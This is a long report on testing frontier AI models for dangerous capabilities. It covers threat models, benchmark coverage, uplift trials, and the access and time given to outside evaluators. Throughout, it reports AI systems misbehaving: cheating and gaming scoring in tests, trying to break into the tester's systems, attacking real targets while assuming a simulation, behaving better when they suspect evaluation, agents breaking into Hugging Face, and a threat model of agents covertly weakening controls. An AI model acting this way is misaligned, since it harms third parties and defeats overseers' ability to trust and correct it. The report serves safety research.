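The administration has also withheld the voluntary testing framework that the order required. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) described a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy over the lack of detail. A week later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the framework, finished in August, was still unpublished. The government reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.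 Some passages may reveal what the classified benchmark measures, but the security argument for withholding the rest is weak. The rest includes who may take part, how long a test lasts and how a developer can dispute a result.

### Separate assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA's double role. The agency's director helps set the classified standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. Nobody outside that process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. This seems to be a practical concern, because broken tools, wrong answers and leaked examples survived in public benchmarks that many researchers had used. The people who write classified tests can make the same errors, with fewer readers to notice them.

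The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess models against the standard. These are private or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. The federation's candidates include MITRE's national security centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and cleared technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on the developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors inspect cloud services for federal use.

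The federation concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, which matters when the government may have only 30 days with a model. These centres are also independent only of developers, not of the government. The NSA itself sponsors the computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would be poorly placed to judge the NSA's work. The other candidates would be better placed to find technical errors, particularly if they could report them to Congress as well as to the agency that made them. The public would still see little, because the plan leaves the benchmark classified, although the federation wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", a company that receives a model before general release.

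### Repeating a test that only cleared staff may see

When a test is classified, "reproduced" can mean only that another authorised team obtained the same result. This is still useful if the second team did not write the test and does not learn the first result until it has finished. The second team can recompute the score from the logs, then repeat the runs on the same version of the model, but outsiders have to trust that it did so.

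Outsiders can partly check the result by testing the same skill with public tasks. The NSA could make this check more useful by publishing how a few older models ranked on its own benchmark. If those rankings closely matched the ones from ExploitBench, outsiders could use that public test as a rough substitute. If a new model later did very well on ExploitBench and the government had not classed it as covered, they would have a specific reason to ask why.

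Before a test, the agency could also publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of a file containing the tasks, scoring code and threshold. The file would need to include a long random number, because otherwise someone who guessed the rest of the contents could find the threshold by trying every percentage from 0 to 100. Once software companies had repaired the flaws used in the tasks, the agency could release the file. Anyone could then use the hash to confirm that the agency had not changed the threshold after seeing the score, though not that the threshold was sensible.

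The agency could also measure how well cleared reviewers catch mistakes. Someone outside the review team could plant known faults in a copy of the test, such as a wrong answer or a tool that returns nothing, and the agency could publish the share that the reviewers found. A result of 9 out of 20, for example, would give readers good reason to distrust the scores without revealing anything about the tasks.

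## How existing tests are matched to high-consequence risks

Reviewers could find every wrong answer and broken tool in a test and still miss a bigger fault if the test measures the wrong ability. Anyone who uses the login test's 63.4% as evidence about an attack on a power grid has to explain how such an attack would happen, which part of it the model would make easier, and why repairing login programs is a good sample of that part. Any of these explanations could be wrong. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper about controls on AI as a weapon, recommends treating benchmarks as claims about measurement because governments may end up using them as policy.

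### From a harm to a score

Matching a test to a risk starts with the risk, such as a deliberate epidemic, and a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to that harm. The threat model has to specify who is acting and what they already have, because advice that would help a student may be useless to a government laboratory. Analysts then look for the step that stops most people today, since help there would add the most danger. They work out which ability a model would need to give that help, write tasks that approximate it, and choose the test result at which someone must act.

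The table follows one threat model for each of three risks.

| Link | Biological weapon | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties | Long failure of power, water or hospitals | People can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model |
| Threat model | Someone with basic technical training tries to make a known weapon | A criminal group without top experts attacks a large network | An agent working inside an AI company secretly weakens the controls on it |
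| Step where a model matters most | Getting failed laboratory work to succeed | Finding an unknown flaw and turning it into a break-in | Acting for a long time without detection |
| Ability | Practical troubleshooting | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software | Long independent work and concealment, with a tendency to use them |
| Tasks | Virology questions, expert red teaming, uplift trials | Attacks on copies of real software and on simulated networks | Behavioural audits, tests of covert ability |
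| Trigger for action | Meaningful help in making the weapon | Significant help with a highly disruptive attack | No agreed score |

In biology, it is difficult to write tasks that represent the limiting step. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, uses the term "bottleneck assessment" for testing the abilities that experts consider necessary for making a weapon. It suggests that an outside reviewer check whether the questions about laboratory procedure represent the bottleneck and are at the right level of difficulty. A quiz about pathogens may measure only general knowledge of microbiology. *The LLM Mirage* makes the same point about chemistry, where a model that can describe a nerve agent may be unable to produce a workable plan for making one.

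An older Anthropic system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) lists about ten kinds of biological test. They include long written virology tasks, virology questions with images, part of a laboratory-skills benchmark called LAB-Bench, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, an uplift trial, and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help. The tests cover different steps, so a developer cannot replace them with a single average.

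Tests of hacking are closer to the real activity, because an evaluator can put a copy of real software in a sandbox and have the agent attack it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, names four such tests: ExploitBench, the public set of flaws in Chrome; ExploitGym; a test built on Firefox 147; and a test built on OSS-Fuzz, a project that searches open-source software for faults. These tests are good evidence about finding and exploiting flaws, but much weaker evidence about the rest of an attack, such as avoiding a company's security staff or keeping a power station offline. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that capture-the-flag exercises may reward skill at puzzles more than skill at attacking.

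Loss of control is the hardest of the three to test, because the harm requires a tendency as well as an ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, addresses this with a written argument of eight main claims. These include that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. Later claims concern whether monitoring and security would stop the harm anyway. Tests support some of these claims, but the seventh is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, and no test can establish that its staff have thought of every important route to disaster.

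### How developers and the EU Code define the trigger

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same judgment for that model, partly because it had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The company released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to the public with extra biological safeguards, and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to users it had vetted.

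No single score produced these verdicts. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the CB-2 judgement depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that its reviewers knew of, a task in designing RNA sequences, dated from May. Testing whether a model can replace an expert probably requires human work. But a regulator could not quickly repeat such tests, and would have to rely on the company's account of them or run its own.

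For automated AI research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development that it can attribute to AI, and it found none with Opus 5.5. This measure is closer to the real concern than any benchmark because it tracks the development work directly. But it depends on internal records that outsiders don't have, although Anthropic reports that external testing of the model was consistent with its conclusion.

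Microsoft's framework tracks whether a model could give "significant capability uplift" to people seeking weapons of mass destruction or planning highly disruptive cyberattacks. It also tracks advanced autonomy, the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. Microsoft still has to decide what test result counts as significant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 25% for its coverage of known risks, because the framework left out persuasion and loss of control without a strong enough justification.

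The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can adopt to show compliance with the AI Act, reduces this freedom to choose. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes its two tracks. On one, a developer starts from what its model can do and looks for systemic risks, which must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. On the other, every developer that follows the Code must assess four named risks:

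- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The Code also lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities for developers to consider, from offensive hacking to colluding with other models. But it does not connect them to the four risks, so each developer has to work out those links itself.

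### What the coverage studies counted

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, made their own connections between the lists and used them to measure how well common benchmarks cover the Code. They reviewed public documents from five large developers and chose six benchmarks with 194,955 questions. Five were in common use, including the MMLU exam, and the sixth was Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions. Experts labelled 597 of the questions with the capabilities and propensities each tested. Of three language models given the same labelling task, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It then labelled all the questions.

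More than 100,000 questions tested whether a model states false things as fact, but none tested for evading human oversight, self-copying, self-improvement or doing AI research. Prandi and colleagues then added up the labels for each of the Code's four risks. The last column here shows separately the questions that most directly test the dangerous ability or tendency.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Most direct questions |
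|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642, on persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyberattack | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31, on autonomy, self-reasoning or seeking power |

The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading because it consists almost entirely of questions about false statements and social bias, and getting a history question wrong is not manipulation. Actual coverage of manipulation is about as poor as coverage of the other risks. The loss-of-control figure is inflated too, because 813 of its 844 questions are labelled "misalignment", and most of those come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. Adding up the counts for each label can also count a question twice.

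The total also seems too high. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in MMLU, but the exam has only about 14,000, so they seem to have included the practice questions distributed with it. Two of the study's tables also give slightly different counts of the questions that test for false statements. These problems affect the percentages but hardly affect the tiny counts of questions that test for dangerous abilities.

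The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. The researchers' own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio's virology questions and SWE-bench, a programming test that many people treat as a rough measure of AI research ability. Neither is among the six benchmarks studied. WMDP is also missing, although it has thousands of questions on hazardous subjects, while the six benchmarks together have 48 on weapons and hacking. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential tests. Their study is therefore good evidence that a developer can't demonstrate safety with the general benchmarks it usually advertises, but it does little to show whether suitable tests exist.

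A year later, in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) started from the four risks and looked for benchmarks to fit them. They linked each benchmark to a specific harm and each harm to one of the risks, because a legal category such as "loss of control" is too broad to link directly to a set of questions. They selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and ran them on 18 models. To reduce the effect of memorised answers, they left the original wording out of the final scores and instead used four kinds of rewording, along with a simulated workplace in which the model was under pressure to help.

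The models' safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers took the worst result for each item instead of the average. The worst result is often more relevant for misuse. Some of the fall may come from rewording the items, though, since a human checker found that only 83% of the sampled changes tested the same harm as the original. The rate was lowest for manipulation.

These scores mainly reflect how a model responds to harmful requests rather than what it can do, though a slider on the project's website lets users give more weight to general ability. Emmerson and colleagues also admit that their coverage is uneven. Nobody knows how much of each risk the 19 suitable benchmarks miss, because there is no complete list of the threat models to cover.

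Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) comes closer to answering that question, though on informal evidence. Apollo had talked to developers, government institutes, academics and other evaluators, and reported a consensus that each risk had far fewer tests than it needed. Existing tests covered only a few threat scenarios and could serve only as spot checks. The finding is two years old and did not come from structured interviews. Apollo also builds such tests and was calling for more money for them. Even so, its explanation is convincing. A more capable model can do more things, so evaluators have more to test, and each test becomes more complicated to build.

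### Why a high score need not mean real danger

A model can do very well on questions about laboratory work without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory. By 2025, frontier models outperformed experts on several benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models also helped novices succeed at practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

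The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond each task's goal, and had to choose their own materials. The virus was harmless. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models often gave wrong advice on assembling DNA, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest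 that novices, unlike experts, often can't spot a bad answer and ask a better question. Benchmark questions don't reveal this difference because experts write them in technical language.

The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish, and because so few people did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial tested models from the middle of 2025, and Hong and colleagues advise against using its result as a worst case. Newer models may give better advice, and novices may now be better at asking for it.

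The trial also left out parts of the threat model, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. An earlier Anthropic trial covered some of this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. A good plan is easier to produce than a working experiment, so a model might raise scores in that trial but help little in the laboratory. The institute found that, as of July 2025, none of the other six developers it examined had reported such a trial. These trials cost far more than a set of questions.

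An agent can also get a high score by cheating. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published counts of cheating attempts in its own hacking tests, and treated them as minimum figures because its monitor may have missed some. In one case, the institute had set up a test wrongly, making it unsolvable. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own systems, though it caused no damage. If it had succeeded, it would have shown a different and possibly more worrying ability than the one being tested.

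### Why a low score need not mean safety

Evaluators call a result rule-in evidence if it shows that a model has a dangerous ability, and rule-out evidence if it shows that the model lacks one. Ruling an ability out is much harder than ruling it in, because a model's failure on a test may only reflect weak elicitation by the evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

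Their best example is a public hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of memory flaws of a common type. Other researchers then built a better scaffold, and the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

How much this matters depends on the threat. For misuse, evaluators need to find only the abilities an attacker could find. That is realistic if the attackers are amateurs and the evaluators have better access to the model, but less realistic if the attacker is a foreign intelligence service or if anyone can download the model. For loss of control, Barnett and Thiergart argue that even an ability no human could draw out is a concern, because the model might use it on its own.

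Failure is most informative on easy tasks. If every version of a threat model requires a certain basic skill, and an AI model lacks it despite strong elicitation, the AI model probably can't complete all the steps. Once a model passes the easy tasks, they can no longer help rule out the threat, but passing them doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons, so it released the model with a stronger set of protections called ASL-3.

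Many more tests have become saturated since then. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model reached the top of many of Anthropic's tests. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This is reasonable when the tests can no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones, but outsiders will find it harder to check an overall judgement than to check whether a score passed 80%.

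Developers also rule out abilities by comparing models. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research because it was weaker than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise relied partly on its finding that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This saves a lot of work and is sound if the assessment of the stronger model was right. If that assessment missed an ability, every model cleared by comparison could have it too.

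Some developers look for warning signs, which are easier abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow the warning sign so closely that both appear between one round of testing and the next. Or a single advance, such as a better scaffold, may produce both at once.

#### Models that suspect a test

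A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it (sandbagging) or behave better than it otherwise would. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had found by January that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Evaluators therefore had to check for sandbagging in tests of ability, though it was not a known cause of low scores.

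The evidence on behaviour is more troubling. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean that the model acted on that possibility. Anthropic used a narrower measure, based on tools that read a model's internal activity. These tools linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. On the forum LessWrong, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

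A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce its cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which took only a couple of days' work, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it held more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would miss about four-fifths of its cheating.

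A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In July 2026, the UK institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a hidden string in a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the usual hacking safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 showed the problem most strongly.

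Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because it may be behaving well only for the test. Newer models did better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed over whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator would need to know which, since only better training would carry over to ordinary use.

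The July test was designed to measure hacking, but it produced some of the year's most useful evidence about loss of control. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking tests.

### A coverage table that marks the gaps

A regulator could require each developer to submit a table with a row for every step of every threat model, including steps nobody has tested. The entries here are for an imaginary new model.

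| Risk | Step in the threat model | Test | What the result supports | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Obtaining materials | None | Nothing | Gap |
| Biology | Solving laboratory problems on paper | Restricted virology questions | Beats experts, so help cannot be ruled out | Good |
| Biology | Doing the work by hand | Novice trial with last year's model | Little about the new model | Out of date |
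| Cyberattack | Exploiting flaws in real software | ExploitBench | Rules the ability in | Good |
| Cyberattack | Crossing a defended network | Simulated network without defenders | Rules in attacks on weak networks only | Partial |
| Loss of control | Hiding work from monitors | Test of covert ability, with strong elicitation | Repeated failure is some evidence against the ability | Partial |
| Loss of control | Misbehaving when it matters | Behavioural audit in which the model often suspected a test | Good behaviour is weak evidence of safety | Partial |
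| Manipulation | Changing many people's beliefs | None | Nothing | Gap |

Counting steps avoids the mistake behind the 88.2% figure, because even a hundred thousand questions about false statements would leave the manipulation row empty. Each entry should also give the model version and the effort put into elicitation, so that readers can tell whether the model failed despite a serious attempt to draw out the capability. Experts who did not write the threat models should look for missing rows, since a developer can make its coverage look complete by leaving out a difficult step.

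A missing test adds little risk if the model clearly fails at an earlier step that nobody could avoid or complete another way. The biological gap is serious for the imaginary model because the model has already passed the written laboratory test. The developer could commission a new trial or, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, apply the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that the model needs them.

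## How an outside test of an unreleased model is carried out

A developer whose coverage table has gaps can ask an outside evaluator to fill some of them before it releases the model. The two sides must first agree on the purpose of the work, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design, or examining whether its conclusions follow from the results. In robustness testing, they test the same safety claim with their own methods, which may include attacking the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example by designing a biology test.

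Tests done for these three purposes produce different evidence. Evaluators who use their own methods are more likely to notice that a test measures the wrong ability than those who rerun the developer's tests. Supplementing the developer's testing may improve it, but doesn't give the public an independent check. A developer that says it "worked with outside experts" could mean any of the three.

### From the contract to the release decision

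The work starts with a contract that sets the dates, the secrecy terms and what the evaluator may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically write a separate contract for each evaluator, on terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper suggests using a "clean team", as in company mergers, which sees the other side's secrets but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. It also recommends a quick way to settle disputes over access, because a week-long dispute can use up all the time for the test.

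Next, the two sides define the claim the test should support. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) describes three kinds of claim and the set-up each needs. To find out what a model can do, the evaluator should give it the best scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would have. To compare models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for all, even if this holds some models back. To test safeguards, the evaluator should mount the strongest attack within the expected attacker's means. The guidance does not cover claims about a model's tendencies, which are essential for judging loss of control, because OpenAI thinks the scaffold's effect on these tendencies needs more research.

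The developer then opens access, usually through a private endpoint. The evaluator connects a harness, tries a few tasks, and checks that the tools work and that each safeguard is on or off as intended. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent. The advice helps because the developer knows its model best, but an evaluator who tries nothing else may miss abilities that the developer also missed.

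During elicitation, the evaluator varies the prompts, scaffold and budget until the model stops improving or time runs out. When the British institute tested attacks on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends reporting a score that is still rising as a lower limit. It also suggests giving the expected cost of one success, since an attacker may be able to pay for many failed attempts.

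After the full set of runs, the evaluator reads transcripts to see how the model got its results, and this review can change the estimate of the model's ability a great deal. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete at a given success rate. GPT-5.4's time horizon at first appeared to be about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

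The developer usually sees a draft of the report. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a formal chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. That influence is hard to prevent when the developer can also require the evaluator to remove secrets. The developer's board may get the full report while the public gets a shorter one.

In voluntary testing, the developer then decides whether to release the model. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for outside verification, compares proposals to give the government a role in that decision. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI's would give it only an advisory role.

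### What each kind of access allows an evaluator to conclude

An evaluator's conclusions depend heavily on how much access they have to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send text and read the output. Grey-box access gives them a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets them train the model further. White-box access lets them examine and alter those workings. Developers can also share documents.

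| Access | What the evaluator can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface, safeguards on | Whether simple requests get harmful help | Whether a failure was a refusal or a lack of ability |
| Version without refusals, filters off | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | Whether better elicitation would get more out of it |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model refused, got stuck or suspected a test | Anything the model did not write down |
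| Word probabilities and further training | More precise scores, and abilities that prompts alone don't bring out | Behaviour that only the internals would reveal |
| Full access to internals | Signs of deception or deliberate failure | How to interpret those signs |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer's own results agree, and which safeguards it uses | Whether practice matches the documents |

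For misuse tests, access to a version of the model without refusals matters most. Visible reasoning matters more when a model might behave differently in a test. For example, Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores could lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it did not seem to be failing on purpose. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo would have missed those signs if it had seen only the answers. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have had access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5.

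The documents a developer gives an outside evaluator may contain little detail. For one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is only as reliable as the company that gives it. Full internal reports would let an evaluator check, for instance, whether the developer had tested the model only with its safeguards on.

Charnock and colleagues combine these items into three access levels. Even the lowest, AL1, includes a version of the model without refusals, visible reasoning and at least 20 business days. AL2 adds word probabilities, further training of the model and a detailed description of the developer's methods. AL3 adds full access to the model's internals and complete internal reports. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but does not define the word in detail. The levels are meant to give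 it a concrete meaning, though a developer could dispute this reading. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests would help a criminal who got hold of it, and an evaluator who studies the filters learns how to defeat them. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants evaluators to get only the information they need and to prove beforehand that they can protect it.

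Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of these risks and offer AL2 now. The model can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators use temporary, logged accounts or work on the company's premises. Their case is convincing for AL2, because developers have already offered most of its parts separately, but less so for full access to internals. Anthropic and the British institute have tried secure hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

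### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose a four-level scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), but theirs rates how much readers can rely on an audit. The scale covers the whole company, including its computing hardware and management, because a careful test of one model reveals little about other models the company uses internally.

| Level | Time | Main access | What it should detect | What it could miss |
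|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, some documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
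| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that also defeats the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An evaluator at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. A reader who knows what AAL-1 means will understand that the evaluator largely took the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the evaluator reruns some of the company's internal tests and checks that the tested model is the one customers get.

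Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year if companies invested in protecting their secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. The detection columns are expectations, since nobody has measured how often audits at each level catch planted problems. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR and Apollo, which would probably do some of the audits.

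### Days instead of weeks

Under the EU's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had only about a week with each of two models released in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

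In 2024 the AI Security Institute estimated that its lightest, automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Its most intensive tests, with full expert red teaming and sometimes uplift trials, took several weeks. An evaluator with one week can do little more than the lightest tests and has no time to follow up a worrying result.

Shared usage caps leave testers even less time. Testers told Axios that researchers often share a single endpoint with a usage limit set by the provider. If each of the login test's 500 runs takes its full 20 minutes, an evaluator who can make 20 runs at once needs a little over eight hours. If five evaluators share that capacity equally, each needs almost 42 hours. That takes up most of the three days in the example record and leaves little time to fix a bad prompt and start again.

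Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that these limits exist because testing is voluntary. Companies don't have to give access, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator who complains about a short test or publishes an embarrassing result may not get access to the next model.

Developers have practical reasons for short tests too. Long tests can delay a release and take up the time of staff who support the evaluators. The developer may also keep changing the model during a 20-day test, so that the evaluator's version differs from the one on sale, but this is a better reason to retest the final version briefly than to shorten the main test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a shorter test, since word probabilities give precise scores from fewer runs, but they also note that evaluators usually need more time to use deeper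 access.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms and working methods in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked with them under contract. They went through most of the same steps as a test of an unreleased model, although they were investigating an incident.

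On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the planned repairs would be enough. It also left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI had handled it well.

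The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, roughly a fifth of the number they eventually received, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They told OpenAI that this left gaps, and it invited them back and eventually supplied more. After six days they had about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. To check for missing transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

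OpenAI had shut down the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and the investigators could not query it. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. They did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

#### A suspect model as the reader

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so people could not read them all. The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, which took about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI also raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off filters that had been interfering with the work. The investigators could not have done the analysis in six days without this help.

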